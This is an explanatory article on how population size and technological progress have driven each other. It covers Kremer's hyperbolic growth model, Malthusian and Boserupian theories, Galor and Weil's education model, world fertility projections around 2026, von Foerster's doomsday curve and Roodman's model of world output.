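# Population, human intelligence and technological progress

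## The argument and where it came from

Economists, demographers and historians study how population size affects the pace of technological progress. One long-standing answer is that more people make more inventions, because there are more people to think of them, and that inventions then let the Earth support more people. If that is right, population and technology have raised each other for most of human history. The argument also gives a reason to worry that birth rates are now falling in almost every country, because fewer people may have fewer ideas.

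Written out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. Each person has some small chance of finding a useful new idea.
2. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so one person's discovery can benefit everyone.
3. A larger population therefore makes more discoveries, and each of its members can draw on all of them.
4. Better techniques, in farming above all, raise carrying capacity, which is the number of people that an area can support with the technology of the time.
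5. The population grows towards the new limit, and the additional people make discoveries faster still.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built these steps into a mathematical model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. He also noted that most models of economic growth at the time already implied that a larger population speeds up technological change, but that economists typically dismissed this implication because they thought it did not fit the facts.

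### Nonrival ideas

Unlike a loaf of bread and most other goods, an idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Kremer credits the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer with the point that, as a result, the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people use it.

Suppose someone invents a better way to store grain, worth 1 unit a year to each person who uses it. The invention is worth 1,000 units a year to a group of 1,000 people and 1,000,000 units a year to a group of 1,000,000, though the inventor does the same work in either case. A stock of 1,000 sacks of grain, by contrast, has to be divided, so each person gets a whole sack in the small group but a thousandth of one in the large group.

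Now suppose that one person in every thousand comes up with an invention of this kind. The small group gets one invention and each member gains 1 unit, while the large group gets a thousand inventions and each member gains 1,000 units. Because the large group also has a thousand times as many people, its total gain is a million times larger.

This arithmetic makes the argument look stronger than it is. It holds only if the thousand inventors never invent the same thing, the thousandth invention is as easy to find as the first, and everyone learns of each one. Much of the dispute over population and progress is about how far reality departs from these conditions.

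The relevant population is the number of people among whom ideas circulate, which is often far larger than the population of any one country. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium had fewer people, but it could use technologies that at least as many people had invented, and it was rich because it had the skills and institutions to put other countries' inventions to work. A small country can therefore be richer than a large one without contradicting the argument. Kremer concedes that population growth within a country could in principle reduce the total research done there, because crowding can make people poorer and poor people may have less chance to do research. He points to the low research output of India and China at the time as a sign that income matters.

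### Malthus, Boserup, Kuznets and Simon

The oldest part of the argument is about food. Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist whose essay on population first appeared in 1798, held that the pressure of population on resources was the fundamental cause of human misery. According to *Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007), Malthus gave new farming techniques an essential but disappointing role, because they relieved the pressure only until population growth restored it.

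Suppose a valley yields 1,000 rations of grain a year and feeds 1,000 people. A better plough raises the harvest to 1,200 rations. At first each person gets 1.2 rations, so more children survive, and the population grows until 1,200 people share 1,200 rations. The valley's carrying capacity has risen by a fifth, but people eat no better than before. Economists call this the Malthusian regime, in which population growth absorbs the gains in output and income per person stays near a fixed level. Population follows technology in this account, which does not explain how the plough was invented.

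In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup drew on cases from South-East Asia and Western Europe to argue that farmers improve their methods because growing populations put pressure on the land. Malthus had seen the same population growth as the source of misery. Kremer objects that if need drove invention, people would put less effort into inventing as they grew richer, but incomes and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. His objection is a serious problem for Boserup's idea as a general theory of progress, but less so for the narrower claim that hungry farmers on crowded land change how they farm.

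Simon Kuznets in 1960, and Julian Simon in 1977 and 1981, made a simpler case that doesn't depend on hardship. Some fraction of any population will be lucky or clever enough to think of something new, so a larger population will contain more potential inventors. Birchenall compares this to a "law of large numbers" and to genetic mutation, where rare random changes occur more often in a larger population. He doubts that the historical record supports the idea, citing evidence from early Africa. Kuznets also noticed that innovation is concentrated in cities, and inferred that each person becomes more inventive in a larger population because people there have more intellectual contact and can specialise more narrowly.

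Boserup's view is easy to confuse with that of Kuznets and Simon, since in both population drives technology. Birchenall describes Kremer's model as a synthesis of Malthus and Boserup, although Kremer rejects Boserup's mechanism and adopts that of Kuznets and Simon. The two mechanisms have different implications for rich countries. Boserup's depends on how crowded people are relative to what they can produce, so it hardly applies to a rich country where few people farm and nobody is short of food. If technology depends instead on the number of potential inventors, as Kuznets and Simon held, a rich country's population matters as much as a poor one's.

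### The argument in reverse

Extra output no longer leads to extra people. As countries grow richer, they go through the demographic transition, the fall from high to low death and birth rates. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too and growth slows. Prosperity now tends to come with small families, the opposite of what happened in the valley with the plough.

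The claim that more people find more ideas, however, does not depend on how people respond to a good harvest. Anyone who credits past progress to a growing number of potential inventors should expect slower progress, other things being equal, once that number stops growing or falls. The worry about low birth rates therefore rests on the same argument that Kuznets and Simon made about growing populations. A smaller population could counter the effect by educating more of its children or putting more of them into research.

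A shrinking population keeps the ideas it already has, because they are nonrival and do not get used up or die with their inventors, but new ideas arrive more slowly. In standard growth models, a permanent decline leads to what economists call the Empty Planet result, in which income per person stops rising as the population shrinks towards zero. In Malthus's half of the argument, population decline has a benefit, since it leaves more land and minerals for each person. When the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde listed the benefits of low fertility for the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, he began with reduced pressure on natural resources.

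### World fertility and population in 2026

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates for each age. As the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College explains, the rate is the sum of the average number of children born in a given year to women of each age from 15 to 44. The rate reflects a single year, so if many women postpone having children, it dips below the average number they will eventually have.

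Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, and the usual figure is about 2.1. It is above 2 because parents have slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can become mothers.

The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.24, down from 5 in 1950. More than two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. World population is still growing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024) put it at 8.2 billion in 2024, which implies about 8.3 billion in late 2026, and projected that it would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

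Growth continues because of what demographers call momentum. The large generations born when fertility was high have had children of their own, and the grandparents are still alive. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that a population can keep growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement. He also said that the number of children in the world has been falling since about 2012.

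Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, a paper for the *Annual Review of Economics*, expect the peak much sooner. "As of 2026, humanity is likely below replacement fertility", they write in the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They add that this has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics, and they name slow growth as the main economic consequence. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that their projected population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the UN's peak and 1.3 billion lower. By the mid-2080s the gap between the two projections would be even wider, because the population in theirs would have been shrinking for three decades.

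Part of the disagreement concerns the replacement threshold. The usual figure of 2.1 births per woman suits a rich country with low child mortality. The Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation for the whole world. Parents have about 1.08 boys for every girl, so it takes 2.08 births to produce one daughter. Only 94 per cent of girls live to childbearing age, which raises the threshold to 2.08 divided by 0.94, or 2.21 births per woman.

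Another part concerns how many babies are born. Fernández-Villaverde puts world fertility in 2024 at 2.18, against the UN's 2.25 for 2023, because national registers keep recording fewer births than the UN estimates. In Colombia, an extreme case, the UN put births at 705,000 for a year in which the national statistical agency counted 510,000. Aris reports that births across 37 countries with recent data fell short of UN projections by about 1.65 million, or 9.3 per cent.

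Neither difference is large. Even the UN's figure of 2.25 is only 0.04 above a threshold of 2.21, so the margin of error is too wide to tell exactly when the world crossed the threshold, or will cross it. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that he was fairly sure the year was 2023, but that better data might move it a year either way. His later essay, *The Luxury of Children* (2026), gave the date as "last year".

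The thirty-year difference comes mostly from what each side expects fertility to do next. The UN assumes that the decline will slow, with world fertility still at 2.2 in 2030 and falling below 2.1 only around 2050. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no sign of slowing. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, separating a trend common to all of them from trends particular to each. The common trend peaked in 1978. The country trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them point down and none is levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. Fertility has dropped fastest in poor and middle-income countries and among women with little money or schooling, the groups that forecasters had expected to keep the average up.

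Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are tentative about causes. None of the usual explanations, such as income, housing costs or women's education, fits that pattern, so they conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. They also point out that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in preferences can have a large effect on the fertility rate. If every second woman has one child fewer, a rate of 1.8 becomes 1.3. They argue that nothing in an economy pushes the rate back to 2.1, and they expect only a small rebound as postponed births arrive.

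Past rebounds support their caution. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. The paper's forecasts, which run 15 years ahead for 130 countries and territories, put more populations below 1.5 than the UN's do.

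Fernández-Villaverde suspects institutional inertia at the UN, whose population division spent decades warning of too many people, but that is a guess about motives. The direction of the UN's revisions is better evidence, since its projection for 2100 is now 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier. The authors' forecast is within the range that the UN considers possible. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his scenario coincides with the UN's low-fertility scenario, and the low end of the IMF's range for 2050 is 8.9 billion people, with fertility at 1.61.

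Fernández-Villaverde acknowledges that the weakest data come from sub-Saharan Africa. A shortfall of births in countries with good registers is a poor guide to births in countries without them. The size and date of the world population peak depend heavily on how fast African fertility falls. Some African countries still have 4 or more births per woman, and the IMF expects the continent's share of world population to rise from 19 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in 2050.

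## A model in which people and technology raise each other

Kremer wrote equations for both halves of the argument, the effect of technology on population and the effect of population on technology. Together, but not separately, they predict that the larger the population, the faster it grows.

### The derivation

The model starts with production on a fixed amount of land:

output = A × N^(1−s)

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and s is land's share of output. Because s is above zero, extra people raise output less than proportionally. Kremer thinks one-third is a generous figure for s, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually get less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land. With s at one-third, doubling the population multiplies output by about 1.59. Dividing output by the number of people gives

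income per person = A × N^(−s)

so the same doubling lowers income per person by about a fifth.

Malthus comes in next. Population grows when income per person is above some level, m, and shrinks when income is below it. The simple version of the model assumes that population adjusts at once, so that income is always m. Setting A × N^(−s) equal to m and solving for N gives

N = (A/m)^(1/s)

When s is one-third, population is proportional to the cube of technology. In Kremer's model, a plough that improves technology by a fifth lets the population grow from 1,000 to 1,000 × 1.2³, or 1,728 people, who harvest 1,728 rations. The harvest exceeds the 1,200 rations in the earlier valley example because the newcomers add to it, whereas the valley's harvest stayed the same however many people worked the land. For small changes, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, so a 1 per cent improvement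 in technology raises population by 3 per cent.

The last ingredient is the supply of ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that inventions improve existing technology by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Then

growth rate of A = α × N

where α is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/s times as fast as technology,

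growth rate of N = (α/s) × N

### Hyperbolic growth

This kind of growth, whose rate rises with the level already reached, is hyperbolic, unlike the two patterns more common in population models.

| Type of growth | Growth rate of population | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r, a constant | Each takes the same time |
| Logistic | r × (1 − N/K), where K is carrying capacity | Each takes longer, until growth stops at K |
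| Hyperbolic | (α/s) × N | Each takes half as long as the one before |

A Malthusian population would grow exponentially if technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size. The logistic curve describes animals with a fixed food supply. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) derives the hyperbolic curve from the logistic one by letting carrying capacity rise at a rate proportional to the population. If the population quickly grows to the new capacity, the two rise together, faster and faster.

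*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) explains the speed of population growth with an example. When a population grows from 10 million to 100 million, it has ten times as many potential inventors, and they improve a technology that already supports ten times as many people. The number of people added each year is therefore a hundred times larger.

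Kremer fitted a straight line to estimates of world population over the last million years and found that the growth rate rose by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people. A population of 1 billion therefore grows by 0.524 per cent a year and would take 132 years to double if that rate stayed constant. But the rate doubles as the population does, so growth from 1 to 2 billion takes only about 95 years, from 2 to 4 billion about 48, and from 4 to 8 billion about 24.

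In Kremer's population figures, the first two of these doublings took roughly 110 and 45 years, the second ending in the mid-1970s. The third should have ended before 2000 under the formula, but the world did not reach 8 billion until the early 2020s. By then the formula no longer gave a finite population, because its doubling times, 95 + 48 + 24 + 12 and so on, add up to 191 years. It therefore predicts an infinite population less than two centuries after the first billion.

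### When ideas get harder to find

The assumption that the growth rate of technology is exactly proportional to population is convenient but arbitrary. Kremer therefore also uses a more general idea equation, which he takes from the growth economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of discovery rises with population. It is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work and above 1 if, as Kuznets thought, they make each other more inventive. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast further proportional gains get harder as technology advances. The simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0. Jones objected that a β of zero did not fit the decades after the Second World War, when population rose greatly but productivity growth did not speed up.

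In the Malthusian regime A is proportional to N^s, so the term A^(−β) becomes N^(−sβ), and

growth rate of N is proportional to N^(λ−sβ)

Land's share determines how much technology has to improve before the population can double. If λ = 1 and β = 1, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology. With s at one-third, the exponent is then 2/3, and population growth still accelerates, though less sharply. With s at 0.1, a figure Kremer uses for an economy with capital, the exponent is 0.9. Technology then has to improve by only 7 per cent for the population to double, so ideas hardly get harder to find in the meantime, which makes old population figures a poor guide to β.

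The population data, which Kremer tests in detail, suggest that λ − sβ is about 1. Many pairs of λ and β satisfy that condition, including λ = 0 and β = −3 when s is one-third. That pair would undermine the argument, because technology would speed up by itself and people would have no effect on it, yet population growth would still appear proportional to population.

Kremer rules this pair out with modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled in the post-war period, and with β at −3 its growth rate should have risen eightfold. He also rejects any negative β, because technological progress would then accelerate ever faster even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, but did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth. Since λ equals 1 + sβ, a β of zero or more means λ must be at least about 1. Kremer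 admits that β could have been strongly negative until recently and positive since, but he sees no reason why one invention should have become less likely to lead to another just as research became more systematic.

Kremer adds a second equation to get exact values for λ and β. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the growing number of people exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times population growth must equal β times technology growth. He puts population growth in the advanced economies at 1 per cent a year and productivity growth at 2 per cent, so λ = 2β. Substituting this into λ − β/3 = 1 gives β = 3/5 and λ = 6/5.

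These values are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. With productivity growth of 1 per cent instead of 2, the same two equations make both λ and β equal to 3/2. The calculation also treats the whole population as researchers. Economists have since estimated β from counts of people who do research, and they get much higher figures for the United States economy as a whole. If β were 3, with λ at 1 and s at one-third, λ − sβ would be zero and Malthusian population growth would not accelerate.

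### Why the acceleration ends

Real populations cannot adjust at once, since children have to be born and grow up. In Kremer's full model, population growth depends on income per person. Growth is negative when people are very poor, reaches zero at income m, climbs to a peak as income rises further, and then declines.

Suppose technology improves fast enough to support 1 per cent more people each year. Income is stable only if it is far enough above m for the population to grow by 1 per cent. Later, when there are more inventors, technology can support 1.5 per cent more people each year. The population still grows by only 1 per cent at the old income, so output grows faster than population, and income rises until the population also grows by 1.5 per cent. Income keeps rising slowly like this until technology can support faster population growth than occurs at any income. Income then rises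 more quickly and passes the level at which population growth peaks, beyond which higher income leads to smaller families.

On Kremer's fitted line, a population of 8 billion would grow by 4.2 per cent a year. According to Golosovsky, the actual rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1962. Golosovsky's equations also show that slow adjustment is only part of the explanation. If population can grow no faster than some maximum rate, hyperbolic growth turns into exponential growth at that rate. The growth rate then stops rising, but it falls only if fertility drops.

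Golosovsky doubts that such a gradual change could produce so sharp a turn. Population growth and the growth of output above subsistence both peaked between 1960 and 1970. He compares this turn to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing, and suggests that globalisation may be its hallmark. He measures globalisation by the share of Europeans living in the European Union or its predecessors, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole world.

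### Galor and Weil on education

Kremer assumes that fertility falls at high incomes, citing several existing theories and evidence of the fall. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), Galor and Weil built a model in which the fall results from parents' choices. They start from an observation about farming by the economist Theodore Schultz. Where methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling is worth little. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children who can work out how to use a new technique do better. Faster technological progress therefore raises the return to education.

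Parents also have limited time, and raising an educated child takes more of it. Suppose an unschooled child takes 10 per cent of a parent's time and a schooled child takes 15 per cent. A parent who can spare 30 per cent can raise three unschooled children or two schooled ones.

While the population is small, technology improves too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile, and gains in output lead to more people rather than more education. This can last for thousands of years, but the population slowly grows, and technology improves faster as it does. Past a certain population size, progress is fast enough for parents to start educating their children, who speed it up further and so make education even more valuable. At first families also grow, because better technology lets parents meet their subsistence needs with less work and spend more time on children. Once families are above subsistence,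 extra income no longer has that effect, and the shift towards schooling reduces births.

English history broadly fits this sequence. Galor and Weil cite figures showing that average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. In England, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Galor and Weil also cite a study of India's Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, in which new technology raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled. This study is better evidence for the model's link between technology and schooling than the English figures, which show only that schooling rose while births fell.

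Parents in Kremer's model have fewer children because they are rich, but in this model they do so because technology is changing fast. A rich country whose technology stood still would therefore go back to large families. Galor and Weil do not firmly predict whether population grows or shrinks in the modern phase, but if it shrinks, education and technological progress decline too.

Population matters as much as it does in their model partly because they assume that the return to education depends on how fast technology is changing. They acknowledge that if it depended on how advanced technology already was, even a constant population would eventually start educating its children and take off. They also don't apply the full model to countries developing today, whose own populations matter much less because they can import technology invented elsewhere.

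### How strong the Malthusian link was

Both models depend on population responding to income. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, measured that response in England between 1250 and 1870, using records of wages and population. They first estimated how much a larger population depressed wages, using the Black Death of 1348 because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy. They found that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in population between the 1340s and the 1360s.

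That number corresponds to s in Kremer's production function, and at 0.7 it is about twice the one-third in his example. Bouscasse and colleagues note that land's share of output may have been lower, about 0.46, if land and labour were poor substitutes. But the number of extra people that a better technique can support depends on how steeply income falls as people are added, so 0.7 is the relevant figure here. At 0.7, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports only about 1.4 per cent more people, compared with 3 per cent in Kremer's example. Putting 0.7 into his two equations gives a λ of about 1.5 and a β of about 0.8, which is still consistent with his claim that λ is at least 1.

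Population also responded slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that England needed more than a century to recover half the population lost to a plague. Income could therefore stay well away from its Malthusian level for a long time. They estimate that productivity grew by 2 per cent per decade between 1600 and 1800. To keep pace, population had to grow by nearly 3 per cent per decade, which on their estimates required an income roughly 40 to 90 per cent above m. A lag of a century or two makes little difference over the tens of thousands of years in which technology barely changed, so Kremer's simple version approximates prehistory reasonably well but the last few centuries badly.

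The timing of English growth is harder for Kremer's model to explain. Productivity began a sustained rise around 1600, after more than three centuries without measurable growth. England's population cannot explain this, because population and wages were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300. Kremer could answer that England drew on ideas from a much larger population abroad, or that α had risen. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest possible reasons for a rise in α, such as printing and the decline of feudalism. Kremer accepts that institutions can matter more than population between countries or over short periods, which would seem to include periods as long as three centuries.

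### Poverty and need

A larger population can also make its members too poor to invent much, as Kremer conceded in the case of India and China. Whether total research falls depends on how steeply each person's research productivity rises with income. If a country's population doubles with no change in technology, and s is one-third, income per person falls to 0.79 of its old level. If research productivity is proportional to income, the doubled population still produces 1.59 times as much research. Total research falls only if productivity rises faster than the cube of income. When Kremer adds capital to the model and lowers land's share to 0.1, the threshold becomes the seventh power.

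Those thresholds are reassuring mainly because he chose low values for land's share. With the English figure of 0.7, doubling the population cuts income to 0.62 of its old level, and total research falls if research productivity per person rises faster than about the 1.4th power of income. If it rose with the square of income, the larger population would do a quarter less research. Extra births could well slow invention in a poor farming country. This problem doesn't arise in the long-run loop because technology improves first, and the population growth that follows only brings income back to its earlier level.

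The demographer Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, but it used Boserup's mechanism instead of Kuznets and Simon's. Population growth accelerates in Lee's model much as it does in Kremer's, so world population data alone cannot distinguish the two. In Lee's model, faster population growth first lowers income, perhaps for several centuries, before the progress it induces raises income again. Even a long series of wage data might therefore show only the decline.

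Kremer's objection to Boserup, that income and the pace of invention rose together, also applies to Lee. But that joint rise happened mostly in recent centuries. Galor and Weil cite estimates that income per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500, and that the English real wage was about the same in 1800 as in 1300. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer Kremer's mechanism to Lee's for the long period when income was flat.

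### One population or many

Fitting the model to world population also assumes that ideas circulated among everyone counted. Korotayev and Malkov think social scientists had good reason to reject this, since nobody in Tasmania or Hawaii in the year 1000 was exchanging techniques with Central Asia. But they answer that most people lived within reach of one another's inventions. Domesticated cereals and animals, the plough, the wheel and metalworking spread across North Africa and Eurasia in the last few millennia BC, and ironworking crossed the whole region within a few centuries. Tasmania had about 4,000 inhabitants, too few to affect the world total. Kremer lets ideas take any length of time to spread, and uses the places they never reached as a separate test.

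## World population and output over thousands of years

Nobody could count the world's population before modern times, so any test of Kremer's model over thousands of years depends on estimates. Most of his estimates come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history.

### How scholars estimate past populations

For dates after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones added up other authors' regional estimates, which rely mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Their figures for 10,000 BC to 200 BC draw on archaeology and anthropology. They admitted to some guessing: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The researcher David Roodman quotes the remark in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

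For three earlier dates, Kremer used figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey multiplied an assumed population density by the area that people inhabited. For 300,000 BC, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

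Kremer uses long population series by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand as a check. Roodman warns that such series are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. He adds that they rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but the versions in Kremer's appendix differ by much more. For about AD 1, Deevey gives 133 million people, McEvedy and Jones 170 million, Clark 256 million and Durand 300 million, the midpoint of a range. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million and Deevey 86.5 million. Roodman uses error margins from a database built for climate research: 5 per cent either way for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

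Even huge errors in population estimates for the most distant past hardly affect the estimated growth rate. Deevey's figures imply average growth of 0.0004 per cent a year between 300,000 and 25,000 BC. If one of the two figures were wrong by a factor of ten, the average would change by less than 0.001 percentage points, because 275,000 years separate them. Growth was certainly far slower then than in modern times. It is much harder to tell how growth changed between the beginning of farming and about 1700.

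### Kremer's regressions

Kremer divided the million years up to 1990 into 37 periods, the first lasting 700,000 years and the last ten. He compared the average growth rate in each period with the population at its start. A straight line fitted to these data accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates and passes almost exactly through zero, as his simple model requires. He then repeated the analysis with other periods, weights and sources.

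| Figures | Periods | Rise in growth rate per extra billion people (percentage points) | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main series | 37 | 0.524 | 92% |
| Main series after 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 91% |
| Main series, long periods weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 62% |
| The same after 200 BC | 27 | 0.548 | 79% |
| Periods of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 85% |
| Clark | 18 | 0.497 | 82% |
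| Deevey | 10 | 0.522 | 98% |
| Durand | 5 | 0.816 | 98% |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 | 55% |
| China | 22 | 1.21 | 30% |
| India | 22 | 4.08 | 78% |

The weighted versions give more weight to long periods, in which wars and epidemics average out. Kremer measures population only at the start of each period, but population can rise a great deal in 200 years, and growth speeds up with it, so the slope for 200-year periods is steeper. The regional slopes are steep because each region held only part of the world's people. These regional results add little independent evidence, because if ideas spread across Eurasia, growth in India depended on inventors everywhere, and India's population may simply have risen along with the world's.

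Kremer also looked for dates when the relation fails by extending the unweighted sample one period at a time. Population was a statistically significant predictor of growth from 4000 BC until the Roman empire began to decline in the second century, and again in 1000 and 1100. It then lost significance for three periods. The Mongol conquests had reduced China's population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people. After 1500, population was not significant only in 1600–1650, the time of the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. In the weighted sample, population was significant at every date after 4000 BC.

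Those disasters explain a few bad centuries, but the fit before 1700 is weak in general. A straight line fitted to only the first 24 periods in Kremer's main series, which end in 1700, has a slope of about 0.18, a third of his figure, and accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. The strong fit of the full sample therefore comes mostly from the last three centuries.

Part of the problem is that population grew faster in early farming times than Kremer's line predicts. In the main series it doubled from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, or 0.069 per cent a year. The line predicts less than 0.01 per cent for so few people. Kremer found some sign of unusually high growth before 200 BC and suggests that people were still settling new land.

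He also defends the model with growth rates averaged over long periods. Average population growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600. But the first average includes five thousand years of very slow growth before 5000 BC. From 5000 BC to AD 1, growth averaged 0.071 per cent a year by his figures, so it hardly sped up over the next 1,600 years, even though the population had risen from 5 million to 170 million by AD 1.

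The choice of source for AD 1 matters just as much. Growth from AD 1 to 1500 averaged 0.061 per cent a year in the main series, but about 0.035 per cent with Clark's or Durand's figures. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and Clark's 256 million in AD 14, growth averaged 0.042 per cent a year until AD 14 and then slowed.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Three decades before Kremer, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population. In *Doomsday*, published in November 1960, they announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates covering the previous two thousand years, as the data journalist Amanda Shendruk recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026).

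Their reasoning, as Roodman reports it, starts from how interaction affects growth. Two separate colonies of bacteria that each grow by 1 per cent an hour also grow by 1 per cent an hour combined. But people can copy one another's inventions, so a larger group may grow faster than a smaller one.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) writes the curve as

N = C/(t* − t)

where t is the year, t* is about 2026 and C is a constant. Each doubling takes half of the time left before 2026. By 2016 the population would have been doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months, according to Shendruk.

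World population reached 4 billion around 1974, when about 52 years were left, so the curve, like Kremer's line, implied 8 billion by about 2000, but the doubling took nearly half a century. The UN projected a population of about 8.3 billion for 13 November 2026.

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, in 1962 according to Golosovsky and in 1968 according to Roodman. On von Foerster's curve, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2026, or about 1.6 per cent in the mid-1960s, 1.9 per cent in the mid-1970s and 2.4 per cent in the mid-1980s. In Kremer's series, actual growth averaged 2.0 per cent in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Because population had run ahead of the forecast in the 1960s, the forecast total stayed fairly accurate long after growth had stopped accelerating. In an interview in *Scientists predicted doomsday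 for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the forecast began to fail around 1993.

The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population from becoming infinite, acting as a "people-stat" that would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. Later fits gave different dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used population, economic and financial data and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. They took the point where the fitted curve becomes infinite as a sign of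 an abrupt change of regime, which they thought had already begun.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman focuses on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thinks output is a better guide to the capacity to innovate than population is. The choice matters after the demographic transition, because output can keep growing and pay for more research even when population isn't growing.

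Roodman's early output figures still mostly reflect population estimates. For 10,000 BC, he multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion. The economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated average income for only a few dates before 1500, and Roodman assumes income rose and fell with population between those dates. As a result, income in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

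In words, his equation is

growth rate of output = (a constant × output raised to a power) + a steady rate of gain or loss + a random shock

If the power is 0, output grows exponentially apart from the shocks. If it is 1, the first term is proportional to output, just as the population growth rate is proportional to population in Kremer's simple model. Any power above 0 can make output infinite within a finite time. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 per cent.

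The handling of shocks in Roodman's model is its main technical advance on earlier work. Kremer treats each period's error as separate, whereas in Roodman's model a shock changes the level of output from which all later growth starts. A plague in early farming times can therefore delay take-off by many centuries. In one set of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one history and was still finite in AD 5000 in others.

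Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Simulations that start from the 2019 level of output give a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of about 16 years either way. If the equation is right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Scaling all the past figures up or down by their margins of error moves the median date only to between 2043 and 2050, but this tests only errors in the same direction. When Roodman fitted the model to population instead of output, the median date moved to 2175.

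Roodman's model also fails one of his own tests. Fitted only to figures up to 1700, it gives a 5 per cent chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again near the top of the predicted range, even when the model took earlier growth into account. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his equation is too simple to capture it.

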